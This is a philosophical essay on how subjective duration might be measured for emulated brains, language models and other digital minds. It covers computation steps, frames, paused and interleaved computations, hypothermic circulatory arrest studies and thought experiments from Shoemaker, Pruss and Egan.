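A simulation would rarely repeat an entire minute of a mind's life exactly unless somebody reran it, but it repeats small blocks constantly, and looking those up seems much less serious. A computer that looks up what one neuron does in a tenth of a millisecond still passes the right signal to the neighbouring neurons at the right stage, as Chalmers's replacement chips do. A step theorist can say that looking up a result is harmless if it replaces only a piece too small for its inner workings to matter to experience. To apply this rule, we would need to know how small the piece must be, a question we could avoid when the computer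 went through every state.

### Programs with no model time

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have experiences. If they do, there is no simulated clock to time those experiences, because the models aren't simulating a process that takes a known amount of time.

Tokens are the obvious substitute. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that tokens come in order, as events do in human experience, and that the number of tokens roughly corresponds to how long people take to communicate. A person would take about two minutes to say a 300-word reply aloud, but that gives no reason to think that two minutes passed for the model.

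The number of tokens also doesn't always match the number of processing steps. The model normally makes one pass through all its layers to produce each token, so a model with 80 layers goes through 24,000 layers of processing to write 300 tokens. To save time, engineers can have a small model draft several tokens and the large one check them in one pass. If each pass produces four accepted tokens, the large model needs 75 passes to write 300 tokens instead of 300, and the text can be identical. When the model reads a long question, it can process thousands of tokens in one pass.

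With the brain emulation, we could reject operations and updates because they didn't keep pace with the brain's processes. A language model doesn't copy a brain, so we have no similar standard for choosing between tokens, passes and layers.

Asking the model wouldn't help much. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) reports a conversation in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the part of an AI describing its experience of time. Such role-play tends to describe human time as a river and the AI's time as mirrors, pools or crystals, each complete in itself and containing an image of those before it. These images fit a program that produces each token from the text so far, but the user had asked for poetry about an exotic kind of time, and the model had learned how to write it from human writing.

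### Bits and thoughts

Some writers have proposed a unit meant to apply to any mind. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in the journal *Zygon* in 1989 that the rate of thinking measures time better than an atomic clock does. He defined a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, and reasoned that every thought involves processing at least one bit of information. On his view, someone who has thought or experienced ten times as much as average has lived ten times as long, even if they are younger. He compared this to Aquinas's idea that the duration of angels depends on changes in their mental states rather than on the movements of bodies.

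Tipler wanted to show that life could last forever in a universe that collapses after a finite time. If processing speeds up without limit as the end approaches, an infinite number of thoughts can fit into the time that remains. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) points out that this requires the universe to collapse eventually, and treats the 1998 discovery that its expansion is accelerating as evidence against that. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, replies that intelligent life will end the acceleration by converting matter into energy. His measure of time could be right even if his cosmology is wrong.

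A thought requires at least one bit, so counting bits gives only an upper limit on the number of thoughts, and that limit may be far too high to be useful. The emulation performs 10¹⁷ operations per model second, but a person has far fewer than 10¹⁷ thoughts in a second. In the 2007 paper, Tipler prefers to count experiences but gives no rule for where one ends and the next begins.

Tipler also makes an exception that is inconsistent with measuring experienced time by the number of bits processed. A computer with a fixed memory of n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs without input it must eventually repeat itself. Tipler thinks that such a machine would have only a finite subjective time, even if it ran for ever and processed an infinite amount of data. If only new thoughts add to experienced time, two identical days of toothache would last no longer than one, which few people would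 accept.

Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, apply a similar idea to Dyson's subjective time, which they interpret as the number of computations possible in a given period. A computation is any change of state in a quantum system, and takes at least roughly

Δt ≈ ħ/kT

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At 300 kelvin this is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, which allows some 4 × 10¹³ changes one after another in a second. That is useful for working out how much a creature could compute as the universe cools. It doesn't measure how much the creature experiences, because the rate depends only on temperature and is the same for a cup of lukewarm tea.

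### A machine with a conscious tick

A unit closer to experience would be one conscious state, regardless of how much processing produced it. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) describes a machine with such a unit built in. This Conscious Turing Machine has more than ten million processors, which compete to place a "chunk" of information on a stage that holds only one chunk at a time. The machine broadcasts the winning chunk to all the processors, and the series of broadcasts is its stream of consciousness. A new competition begins at every tick of the machine's clock. Blum and Blum set the clock at about ten ticks per second, after the alpha rhythm, and give the machine a lifetime of about 10¹⁰ ticks, or roughly 32 years.

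The tick would avoid the problems with operations and updates, though Blum and Blum don't propose it as a measure of felt time. Each tick would have one conscious chunk whether the hardware performed a thousand operations or a billion. The machine's design doesn't depend on running at ten ticks per second of clock time, so an operator could run it at ten thousand without changing the stream of chunks. A pain that won the competition a hundred times in a row would last a hundred ticks at either speed. But the tick works as a unit because Blum and Blum designed the machine to have it. Nobody has found a single clock of this kind in the brain, and the evidence for discrete perception doesn't point to one frame rate for consciousness as a whole.

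### Merino-Rajme's quanta

In *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration* (2014), the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme looks for the unit in human experience and calls it a quantum. A quantum is a short stretch of experience that feels like a single whole, such as hearing the "ding-dong" of a doorbell. It is one way of understanding the specious present. In her theory, a very short event feels as long as the share of a quantum it seems to take up, and the felt length of a longer event depends on the number of quanta.

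Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, uses the theory to explain a familiar puzzle. Three hours at a good party can feel like no time, yet neither the guests' speech nor a falling wine glass seems unusually fast. If each short event feels as long as usual, it's hard to see why the whole evening feels short. The person wasn't unconscious for most of the party, and hasn't forgotten more of it than they would of a dull one.

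She answers that the mind keeps a rough count of only the quanta it notices. Someone absorbed in a party notices fewer quanta, so the count is low. During a boring film, their attention wanders and they notice more, so the count is high. If each quantum lasts half a second, three hours contain 21,600 of them. A party guest who noticed only a third would count 7,200 and feel that an hour had passed.

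The theory therefore offers two possible measures. The number of quanta a person notices is meant to explain how long the party feels, while the number they have might measure how much experience it contained. Neither number would depend on execution speed in a closed simulation, since a fast run contains the same quanta and the mind notices the same ones. But the two numbers can differ greatly for the same three hours, so a step theorist would have to say which one matters.

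Music is a difficult case for the attention-based explanation, because listening to music involves experiencing time, yet time can fly while we listen. In *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, Merino-Rajme now argues that absorbed attention breaks felt time into fragments.

### Mogensen on counting frames

Mogensen thinks the theory works better without the counting. If each quantum is one unit of felt time, a mind with more quanta per minute has more felt time per minute, whether or not it notices them. He then asks why the number of quanta, or frames, should affect how bad a pain is.

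Defenders might reply that a frame of pain is the unit that makes up longer pains. Mogensen again answers with the example of the continuous mind, whose eight hours of unbroken pain might count as a single experience. Other ways of counting its frames also fail. If a minute of its pain contains uncountably many frames, so does a second, and the count doesn't distinguish them. If its pain has no number of frames, it can't be compared with anyone else's.

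Shorter frames might also make pain worse by revealing peaks that longer frames average out. Some philosophers think the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8. A mind with long frames feels a steady 5, which has a badness of 25, while a mind with short frames feels both levels, with an average badness of (4 + 64)/2 = 34. Mogensen points out that nobody knows whether longer frames average pain in this way. This explanation also gives no reason to think shorter frames would make a steady pain worse.

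Mogensen's remaining suggestion is that we may be unconscious between frames without noticing. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, experience fills a fraction x/(x + y) of the time. Extra frames could fill the gaps, but once the gaps have gone there is no more time to fill. The amount of experience can therefore increase by a factor of at most

(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

Suppose that frames last 20 milliseconds and gaps last 80.

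| | Frames per second | Length of each frame | Experience per second of clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 20 ms | 0.2 seconds |
| Twice as many frames | 20 | 20 ms | 0.4 seconds |
| No gaps left | 50 | 20 ms | 1 second |
| Everything five times faster | 50 | 4 ms | 0.2 seconds |

The limit here is 1 + 80/20 = 5. For a fast mind to have a thousand times as much experience per second as a slow one, the slow mind would have to be unconscious for 99.9 per cent of its waking life. The bottom row applies to an emulation, because speeding up the whole program shortens the frames as well as the gaps. The emulation then has five times as many frames per second but no more conscious time. Relatedly, Mogensen says he knows of no reason to think that frames stay the same length as they become more frequent.

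These figures add up the clock time that the frames fill, so the limit applies only to someone who already measures experience by the clock. Mogensen acknowledges this and concludes that the suggestion doesn't support felt duration. A step theorist who counts the frames themselves gets five times as many in the bottom row, and a thousand times as many at a thousand times the speed. Such a theorist can also count frames that take no time, if such frames are possible. A second with ten instantaneous frames of pain would contain no pain by the clock-time measure, which seems wrong if each frame is painful. The step theorist still lacks an answer to Mogensen's question about why the number of frames should matter.

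### Comparing minds of different designs

As with Lee's internal timekeepers, a comparison between two kinds of animal can depend on which process we choose. Tomasik mentions a general rule that larger animals have slower heart rates. By this rule, a mouse's heart beats about 3.2 times as fast as that of a cat a hundred times its weight. In a theoretical model based on how much glucose brains use, neurons fire on average 6.18 times per second in mice and 4.47 in cats, a ratio of only 1.4. Tomasik doubts that heartbeats track subjective time and is unsure whether firing rates do.

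It may be unclear which processes to compare in minds that have no common design. Mogensen raises this problem for theories that measure felt time by the amount of thinking. He says that as minds become less alike, comparing their amounts of thought becomes like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The two flows have no common unit. Using frames as the common unit for minds would assume that a frame in a very simple mind contains as much felt time as a frame in a human one.

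The Conscious Turing Machine shows how large the disagreement could be. Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, think their machine is clearly buildable, so someone might one day need to convert a million of its ticks into human time. If we match its conscious chunks to cycles of the alpha rhythm, ten ticks equal one human second and a million ticks come to about 28 hours. But a chunk has to win at least 24 rounds, one per tick, to reach the stage. According to a theory that Blum and Blum compare with their own, a stimulus takes up to about 300 milliseconds to pass through unconscious processing in the human brain. If 24 ticks correspond to 300 milliseconds, 80 ticks equal one human second and a million ticks come to about three and a half hours.

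Neither conversion is obviously better. A clock-time theorist doesn't need a conversion, because on that view an hour of pain lasts an hour in any kind of mind. A step theorist has to find a reason to prefer one, or accept that the machine's experience has a length in ticks but not in human hours.

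## Whether a halted computation experiences the gap

A count of ticks doesn't measure the time between them, which an operator can make as long as they like by slowing or stopping the computer. In a draft of *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (2025), quoted by Campero and colleagues, the philosopher Derek Shiller asks what would happen if somebody paused a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. Would the experience stretch over the whole interval, or would the mind feel nothing until the program resumed? He also asks whether a processor's experiences would come and go if it ticked once in a millennium and did nothing in between.

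The mind itself couldn't tell us. Suppose an emulated woman with toothache lives in a closed simulation, and the operator stops the program after update 5,000. If sₙ is the state of the simulation after update n, the program calculates

sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ)

Update 5,001 is calculated only from the stored state, so the result is the same whether the halt lasts a nanosecond or a thousand years. The woman finishes her sentence and remembers no interruption. But she would remember none even if she had been in pain for the whole thousand years, because forming a memory would have changed the stored state, and it stayed the same throughout the halt.

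### Time without change

Aristotle observed in the *Physics* that when our minds don't change, or we don't notice them changing, we don't realise that time has passed. He mentions a legend about people who slept among the heroes in Sardinia and, on waking, joined that moment to the moment they fell asleep, cutting out the interval between. Aristotle also held that time does not exist without change. If so, a pause of the entire universe would last no time, and there would be no gap to experience.

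Shoemaker (1969), in *Time Without Change*, argues that time could pass while nothing at all changed. He grants that nobody could be aware of such an interval during it, because someone who knows they have watched an object for two minutes, and a minute later knows they have watched it for three, has changed. But people might have good reason, before or after the interval, to believe in it.

Shoemaker imagines a world with three regions. From time to time, everything in one region stops for exactly a year while people in the other two look on. When they go in afterwards, eggs laid just before the freeze are still fresh and a glass of beer still has its head of foam. A man who stopped mid-sentence finishes it, and neither he nor his listeners notice an interruption. Of the people who were frozen, only those who were looking into another region see anything odd, such as saplings turning instantly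 into trees.

Region A freezes every third year, B every fourth and C every fifth. People in C therefore see A and B freeze together every twelfth year, people in B see A and C freeze together every fifteenth, and people in A see B and C freeze together every twentieth. Since 60 is the smallest number divisible by 3, 4 and 5, the same pattern implies that all three regions freeze together every sixtieth year. Nobody sees that freeze, but the inhabitants would have reason to believe that a year had passed in which nothing happened anywhere.

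A sceptic could say that all three regions skip their freeze in the sixtieth year. Shoemaker replies that this rule fits the observations but is more complicated, and he adds a detail that would make it look contrived. Suppose freezes vary in length, and people find their limbs harder to move before each one, for longer before a longer freeze. The sluggishness before the sixtieth year might then predict freezes too long to fit into that year without overlapping.

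It is harder to explain how a total freeze could end. The world is in the same state throughout the freeze, so if that state were enough to restart things, the freeze would have ended at once. Shoemaker suggests that the world might restart because it has been frozen for a whole year. He admits that nobody would accept this kind of causation in the actual world, but sees no conceptual reason why the inhabitants of a very different world could not accept it.

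A paused computer raises neither difficulty. Anyone outside can time the pause with a clock, and it ends when the operator presses a key. The pause resembles a freeze in a single region. The rest of the world keeps changing, so even Aristotle could agree that a thousand years had passed. If the woman's simulation had a camera pointing at the outside world, she could also tell that time had passed, because the view would change in an instant.

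None of this shows that anyone experiences the interval. Shoemaker writes as though the people in a frozen region are unconscious for the year. But in a footnote he considers someone whose memory goes back only a minute and who knows, at each moment, only that the object in front of them hasn't changed during the last minute. He leaves open whether that person's mind is changing. If it isn't, a mind could be aware of a stretch of time while remaining in a single state, and perhaps a computer could hold such a state.

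### The processor in the freezer

Pruss (2017), in *Consciousness in transitions*, argues that holding a state is not enough for consciousness. After each tick of a processor's clock, signals run through its circuits and put it into a new state, which it holds until the next tick. Pruss asks whether a machine made conscious by computing would be conscious while changing state or while holding one.

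Cooling a processor almost to absolute zero while it is holding a state doesn't disturb that state, so if the processor is warm again by the next tick, the computation continues as usual. Pruss finds it implausible that the computer would be conscious while frozen. Since the frozen processor is doing just what it does between any two ticks, he concludes that it isn't conscious between ticks at normal temperatures either, and that any consciousness it has must occur in the transitions.

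Cooling would disturb the clock, but Pruss doesn't count the clock as part of the conscious system. A person could supply the ticks by tapping a telegraph key, and that wouldn't make the person's hand part of the computer's mind.

The argument depends on us being surer about the frozen computer than about the warm one. That confidence may come from what we know about animals. Extreme cold stops the processes that keep an animal's brain working, but it stops nothing comparable in a processor that was only holding a state. Someone convinced that a running computer is conscious without interruption could therefore reason the other way and conclude that the frozen one is conscious too. Pruss's direction seems more natural, but he says he is only trying to work out the best functionalist view.

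### The gaps in an ordinary computer

Pruss's conclusion applies to every clocked processor, including those that nobody has paused. Suppose the signals in a processor take 0.4 nanoseconds to settle after each tick. The smaller of the two computers in the earlier example needed a billion ticks to emulate one second of a brain's activity. The table shows how that computer would spend those ticks at three clock rates.

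| Clock rate | Length of the run | Share of the time spent changing state | Total time spent changing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion ticks per second | 1 second | 40 per cent | 0.4 seconds |
| A million ticks per second | 17 minutes | 0.04 per cent | 0.4 seconds |
| One tick per thousand years | A trillion years | Almost none | 0.4 seconds |

If consciousness occurs only during transitions, the answer to Shiller's second question is that the slow machine's experiences come and go. But the fastest machine in the table differs only in having shorter gaps. Its experiences also come and go, a billion times a second, and it is unconscious for 60 per cent of the time.

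A single transition is also far too small to be an experience. It advances the emulated brain by a billionth of a second, whereas a throb of toothache might take a tenth of a second. The throb would then consist of 100 million transitions with gaps between them. If gaps of 0.6 nanoseconds don't break up the throb, we need a reason to think a gap of a thousand years would.

A long halt might differ from the brief gaps between steps because a process can include short pauses but not long ones. A typist is still typing between keystrokes, but not while away on holiday. There is no exact moment at which the typist stops typing, and it hardly matters where we draw the line, but whether somebody is in pain doesn't seem to depend on where we draw a line. A limit in seconds would also make experience depend on an outside clock, and step theorists deny that it does. They could instead set the limit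 relative to the computer's usual pace, but then a machine that always ticks once in a thousand years would count as pausing only briefly between ticks.

The other possibility is that no gap, however long, breaks up the throb. A single throb could then begin before the pause and end a thousand years later.

### Holding an experience

An alternative to Pruss's view is that an experience lasts as long as the computer holds the state. Mogensen suggests that human consciousness might "sample and hold", as a liquid crystal display does when it keeps an image on screen until the next refresh. If a computer's held state works the same way, a processor is conscious between ticks, and the woman has a toothache throughout the pause.

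Functionalism seems to leave room for this. According to Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, Shiller takes functionalists to require both the right dynamics and the right state within those dynamics. The post treats this as equivalent to requiring the right organisation and the right transitions between states. But the two requirements differ for a halted computer, which remains in its last state and would go on to the next if the clock ticked, but undergoes no transitions. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, describes functionalism as identifying experiences with patterns of state *changes*, which favours Pruss.

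The comparison with a screen also conflates a percept sustained by ongoing activity with a state that merely remains in memory. If a human brain sustains a percept for 50 milliseconds, the neurons behind it presumably keep working during that time. To copy this, an emulator that updates every 0.1 milliseconds would have to calculate its state 500 times while the percept stayed the same, though the state might not change at every update. Those calculations stop when the operator halts the program, so Mogensen's suggestion does not directly support the idea that a state in the computer's memory can sustain an experience by itself.

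That idea has another problem. An operator can copy the woman's state to a disk, switch the computer off and store the disk. If holding the state were enough for toothache, the disk would have toothache for as long as it was stored, and each backup copy would have its own.

A defender can reply that a disk doesn't have the right dynamics, since nothing in it is ready to calculate the next state. But suppose somebody cuts the wire that carries the clock signal during the pause. The memory doesn't change, and nothing was moving before, but the computer can no longer continue, so the reply implies that cutting the wire would end the toothache. Campero and colleagues describe a general objection to making consciousness depend on what a system *could* do. An anaesthetic presumably works by blocking activity that would otherwise have happened, not by removing possibilities the brain was never going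 to use.

Not everyone accepts this objection. According to integrated information theory (IIT), as Campero and colleagues note, even inactive parts of a system count, so a silent neuron can contribute to an experience because it could have fired. But this gives little support to the idea that a halted computer has experiences. While the clock is stopped, each part stays in its present state regardless of what the other parts are doing. Cutting the connections between the parts would therefore not change what happens next, so by IIT's measure the system has no integrated information.

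A paused computer is still physically active. Seth points out that keeping 1s as 1s and 0s as 0s takes energy, and the most common kind of computer memory loses its electric charge so quickly that the machine has to rewrite it many times a second. Even for someone who ties experience to physical activity, this rewriting is a poor candidate for what makes an emulated toothache hurt, because it is the same whatever the memory contains.

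### Brains that stop during surgery

The nearest human equivalent to a pause is deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which surgeons cool a patient to below about 20°C and stop the flow of blood, usually to operate on a major blood vessel near the heart. According to *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system*, electrical activity in the brain stops at an average of 17.5°C, measured in the upper throat behind the nose, but the temperature varies considerably between patients. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that 75 to 88 per cent of patients still have some activity at 20°C, and that in one study patients had to be cooled to 12.7°C before activity stopped in more than 95 per cent of them.

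*Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass* describes how the brain's electrical activity returns when surgeons restore blood flow and warm the brain. Many patients recover their memories and personalities, which is good evidence that a mind can resume after measurable electrical activity has stopped.

"Silence" here means that an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of voltages from the scalp, shows almost nothing. *Surgery on the aortic arch and feasibility of electroencephalography (SAFE) monitoring*, a plan for a study of newborns, sets the threshold at less than two millionths of a volt for three minutes. Small or deep activity could continue below that threshold. Chemical processes certainly continue, but more slowly, which is why surgeons estimate that a patient can safely spend only 20 to 30 minutes in this state without blood flow. The brain also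 doesn't restart from exactly where it stopped. In studies covered by *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, patients whose continuous activity took longer to return were more likely to have neurological problems afterwards.

Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, looked for signs of experience during the arrest itself. They enrolled 36 patients and set up a tablet to show each one pictures and repeat the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones every five minutes. The tablet worked for 29 patients. The researchers interviewed 35 of the 36, typically six days after surgery, and nobody remembered the words or the pictures. Three patients named the right fruits when asked for the first three that came to mind. This might be a trace of unconscious learning, but many people would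 name those fruits anyway.

Three patients had other memories. One recalled a conversation with God about whether to go to the good place or the bad place. Another remembered Australian voices shouting and a nurse who tried to take blood after the operation. The third remembered someone endlessly repeating the same things, and laughter outside a room in intensive care. At least some of these memories must come from after the arrest. The researchers had no usable EEG recording from any of the three.

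Ross and colleagues had usable recordings from only nine patients. Six showed no brain waves during the arrest, and three showed slow delta waves, which are typical of deep sleep. They think their results suggest some potential level of consciousness during the arrest. This evidence is weak, because delta waves also occur in people who report no experience, and nobody knows when the remembered experiences took place.

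Better recordings would not solve the main problem. The patients are already under general anaesthetic when their brains go quiet, so the operation doesn't interrupt a waking experience in the way Shiller imagines. Anaesthetics can also prevent people from forming memories, so a patient who remembers nothing may still have experienced something. And if a patient correctly remembered a word spoken during the arrest, some part of the brain must have been active enough to record it, so the memory would not be evidence that a stopped brain can have experiences.

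### What the four views imply about a pause

On the step view, a pause adds nothing to subjective duration because it contains no steps. The woman's toothache lasts as long for her as it would have without the pause, and a processor that ticks once in a thousand years would give her the same toothache as a fast one. A step theorist doesn't have to decide whether held states are experiences, since holding a state for longer doesn't add a step. But an operator who looks in after 500 years might reasonably ask whether the woman is in pain *now*, and counting steps doesn't answer that. The step theorist could say that the pain has started and not yet finished, although none of it occurs that year.

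On the clock-time view, how much pain a pause adds depends on how painful the held state is. If the toothache has intensity I during a pause of length T, the pause adds I × T to the total. A thousand-year pause therefore adds a thousand years of toothache if the intensity stays the same, and nothing if it drops to zero.

If the held state is painful, an operator who stops the program for two weeks during a toothache causes two weeks of toothache. If it is painless, the clock-time view has the awkward result described earlier, that the amount of pain in a slow run depends on whether the computer takes longer over each step or waits longer between steps.

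Lee's no-metric view implies that the pause can't make the toothache feel longer, because no stretch of experience has a felt length. When the program resumes, the toothache will seem to the woman to have lasted as long as it would have seemed to without the pause. The view leaves open whether she experiences anything during the pause. Suppose the operator stops the program partway through the processing that underlies one of Lee's atoms, which are experiences with no parts. The stages of that processing are not themselves experiences. Then either the single experience takes a thousand years, or the interruption prevents it from occurring, in which case the woman will remember an experience she never had.

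Supporters of the physical-process view disagree. Seth thinks the emulation probably had no experience to interrupt, and that a living brain can't simply hold its state during a pause. Under IIT, a conventional computer also lacks the experiences of the brain it emulates, but other hardware might have them. If somebody stopped such hardware for a thousand years, its experience would end when the parts stopped affecting one another and resume when they started again. Hardware that always updated once in a thousand years would instead have a time grain of a thousand years, so its experience would consist of very long moments without gaps.

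## Computations that are interleaved, reordered or laid out in space

As Shiller mentions, an operating system routinely pauses a program, copies the processor's state into memory, uses the processor for another task, and then resumes the first program. In "time-slicing", programs take turns like this for a few milliseconds each, so to a user they all seem to run at once.

Suppose a processor emulates two people, A and B, by turns. Each turn lasts 10 milliseconds of clock time, which is long enough for 100 updates. Each update advances the model by 0.1 milliseconds, so a turn covers 10 milliseconds of model time.

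| Slice | Whose turn | State loaded | State saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | a₀ | a₁₀₀ |
| 2 | B | b₀ | b₁₀₀ |
| 3 | A | a₁₀₀ | a₂₀₀ |
| 4 | B | b₁₀₀ | b₂₀₀ |
| 5 | A | a₂₀₀ | a₃₀₀ |
| 6 | B | b₂₀₀ | b₃₀₀ |

If we read only A's rows, the states run from a₀ to a₃₀₀ with none missing, because each slice starts from exactly the state in which A's previous slice ended. The same is true of B. The two histories are also independent, since the processor calculates

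aₙ₊₁ = F(aₙ) and bₙ₊₁ = G(bₙ)

and B's state doesn't appear in the rule for A. If B had a toothache, A's states would be the same.

After 60 milliseconds of clock time, each person has advanced by 30 milliseconds of model time, as if each had a computer running at half speed. On the step view, each has 30 milliseconds of experience. On the clock-time view, the amount depends on whether A's experience continues during B's turns. The same question arises for a longer pause.

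### Many conversations on the same chips

Companies that offer chatbots mix computations more thoroughly than this. They run language models on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many small cores that work in parallel. Shiller (2026) explains in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* that the same cores may work on different layers of a model, or on different users' requests, in rapid succession. A conversation may move to different processors between replies or partway through one. Some services use separate machines for reading the user's text and writing the answer.

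Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compares this to corresponding with an agency of identical writers. A different writer may answer each letter, and may write ten words for other customers between one word of the answer and the next.

Several conversations can even go through one operation together. A layer of a language model multiplies a row of numbers, which represents a piece of text, by a fixed grid of weights, W. To save time, a server can stack the rows from two conversations, x₁ and x₂, and multiply them both at once:

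(x₁ ; x₂) W = (x₁W ; x₂W)

Apart from tiny rounding effects, each row of the result depends only on the matching row of the input. The conversations therefore stay as separate as A and B in the table, although they are processed together.

Shiller asks what would happen when a GPU cluster interweaves many of a model's computations, if those computations would produce consciousness when they ran alone. He draws two answers from debates about personal identity: the cluster can contain many interwoven minds, or at most one. He considers both coherent and doesn't think it is clear how to choose between them.

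A step theorist will probably prefer the first answer, because they already identify a mind's history with a chain of states. The second may appeal to people who think survival depends on hardware. The philosopher Peter Unger, for example, holds that a person survives as long as the physical basis of their core mental capacities, such as awareness and reasoning, survives. A and B have the same physical basis, so this view gives no obvious way to count them as two.

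But if the processor has only one mind, it is hard to say what that mind experiences during the 60 milliseconds. It might alternate between A's experiences and B's, yet neither person's thoughts would show any sign of this, because neither can remember the other's turns.

### Whether a mind needs lasting parts

The interleaving could also prevent either person from having experiences. Shiller proposes that functionalists should require the parts that fill functional roles to have "integrity". Roughly, each part should be a coherent thing in its own right, not something we can identify only by tracing how the whole system works.

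One of Shiller's examples is a machine he calls the brain transducer. It takes in a frozen human brain, dismantles it, and builds a new one from different atoms, frozen in the state the first would have reached a moment later. The new brain then goes back into the machine. The series of brains passes through all the states of somebody having an experience, but Shiller's intuition is that nobody has the experience. He claims only that this verdict is plausible even if functionalism is true.

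He thinks a neural network on an ordinary computer works in a similar way. The numbers that represent its activity do nothing by themselves. A processor reads them and writes new ones, often in a different part of the memory. If a controller sends each layer's work to whichever processor is free, the hardware that will run the next layer may not have been chosen while the current layer is being calculated.

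Shiller uses "enbrainment" for the degree to which dedicated hardware carries out the main parts of a mind's algorithm. Brains are fairly enbrained, since the visual cortex processes vision for the same person year after year. General-purpose computers have little enbrainment, and sharing one between minds A and B reduces it further.

Under a strict requirement of this kind, A might lose her experiences if an operator started running B on the same processor in the gaps between her steps, which would be odd because all her states would stay the same. Shiller imagines a project that borrows brain circuits from sleeping volunteers for outside calculations, and finds it hard to say who, if anyone, would experience what. If somebody borrowed a waking person's neurons for a microsecond at a time, and always restored them before the person needed them, the person would go on describing the colours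 in front of them as usual. It is hard to believe that they would have stopped experiencing those colours.

Supporters of integrity can reply that such descriptions prove little. As Shiller points out, anything with a brain's functional organisation will describe its experiences as a brain does, including the strange systems that the integrity requirement is meant to exclude. Shiller is unsure how much most of the possible requirements matter.

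### Counting to ten in the wrong order

Time-slicing keeps each person's states in their usual order. The novel *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) describes experiments that go further. Paul Durham makes an emulation of himself, called a Copy, that runs seventeen times slower than a brain. He asks the Copy to count to ten at what it judges to be one-second intervals, and he varies how often the computer produces a complete description of the Copy's brain.

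The interval starts at one millisecond of model time and rises over eleven trials to ten seconds. At ten seconds, the whole count fits between two complete descriptions. Durham also runs a second Copy as a control, with identical sensory inputs but an unchanged interval.

Apart from some unease, the Copy feels no different. When the interval is a fifth of a second, he waves a hand in front of his face and the movement looks smooth. When it is two seconds, he still seems to hear himself say every number. He reasons that the equations are too complex to solve in one step, so the computer must work through vast numbers of partial results, which may contain the events in between. This experiment therefore changes how the computer divides up its work, much as a variable update interval does, but it doesn't reorder the events.

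In a later experiment, the computer jumps to the Copy's state at the end of ten seconds and then works backwards through the earlier ones. The state in which he remembers the whole count comes first in clock time, but he experiences the count in the normal order. The web page *Dust* objects that the computer couldn't produce those memories without first calculating the states that led to them. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Egan agrees that the jump is almost certainly impossible. He doubts that HashLife, the algorithm that skips generations in the Game of Life, could skip steps in simulating a body, because complex patterns are unlikely to benefit from it.

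He suggests a version that would work, in which the computer reaches the final state by calculating every intermediate state in an obscure code, and only then produces the ordinary versions in reverse. But this makes the experiment harder to interpret. If the code makes no difference to experience, the Copy has already counted to ten in the normal order before the reversed part begins. If the code does make a difference, any experience has to come from the ordinary versions. The computer could produce those by translating the coded states one at a time, so that no ordinary version helped to cause another.

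Egan also accepts that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy would end up in the same state whatever he had experienced. They still help separate clock time, causal order and the content of experience, which normally go together. If the order of experience follows clock time, the reversed count runs from ten to one. If it follows causes, the count runs from one to ten, because the computer needed the earlier states to work out the later ones. If it follows content, the count also runs from one to ten, because the Copy remembers saying "six" when he says "seven".

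The novel's "dust theory" goes further and requires no causal process linking the states. It holds that a mind's states can be scattered through space and time and still make up an experience, as long as they fit together. Some readers insist that the states must be causally connected, and Egan answers that, on this theory, causality is nothing more than correlation between states. He doesn't take the theory very seriously. He argues that if every arrangement containing an observer were real, nearly all observers would be surrounded by chaos, whereas our universe follows simple and uniform laws. That is a good reason to doubt the theory, but it leaves open what puts experiences in order.

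### A life at one turn of the crank

In a blog post, Pruss describes a computation whose steps all happen at once. He imagines an enormous system of gears that performs all the computations of a person's brain over a lifetime, with separate gears for each intermediate result. The gears are perfectly rigid and mesh perfectly, so when someone turns the crank, they all move together. Each result still depends on results earlier in the chain of gears, but not on anything that happened at an earlier time.

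Pruss argues that if a computational theory of mind is true, the gears produce many years of conscious life without any real succession in time. He concludes that either such theories are false, or the subjective flow of consciousness doesn't need real time.

*Computationalism and subjective time* (Pruss 2024) makes the same point with a Game of Life laid out in space. Cells fill a three-dimensional grid, and each horizontal layer instantly causes the layer above it. A full cell with two or three full neighbours in its own layer makes the cell above it full, and so does an empty cell with exactly three. Otherwise, the cell above is empty. A line of three full cells therefore produces a line at right angles to it in the next layer, and a line in the original direction in the layer after that. On a computer screen this pattern flips back and forth, but here it is a stack of crossed bars that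 disappears a moment later.

Life can carry out any computation, so a tall enough stack could carry out the computations of a conscious mind. A computationalist could require the steps to follow one another in objective time, but Pruss thinks this would be ad hoc. He thinks it is better to accept that subjective time need not have anything to do with external time.

On the clock-time view, the amount of experience shrinks as we run Simone's life in fifty minutes, then in one second, then in less and less time. The gears are the limit of this series, where everything happens at once and the amount of experience is zero. A defender of the view would have to say either that the gears have no experiences or that they have a lifetime of experiences whose total amount is zero.

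Pruss suggests that the computationalist could also reply that causal order is itself a kind of time. A thing might have an internal time, consisting of the causal order of the interactions within it, that is as real as the time outside. The gears would then have succession after all, though Pruss thinks they would need to form a single unified thing rather than a collection of parts.

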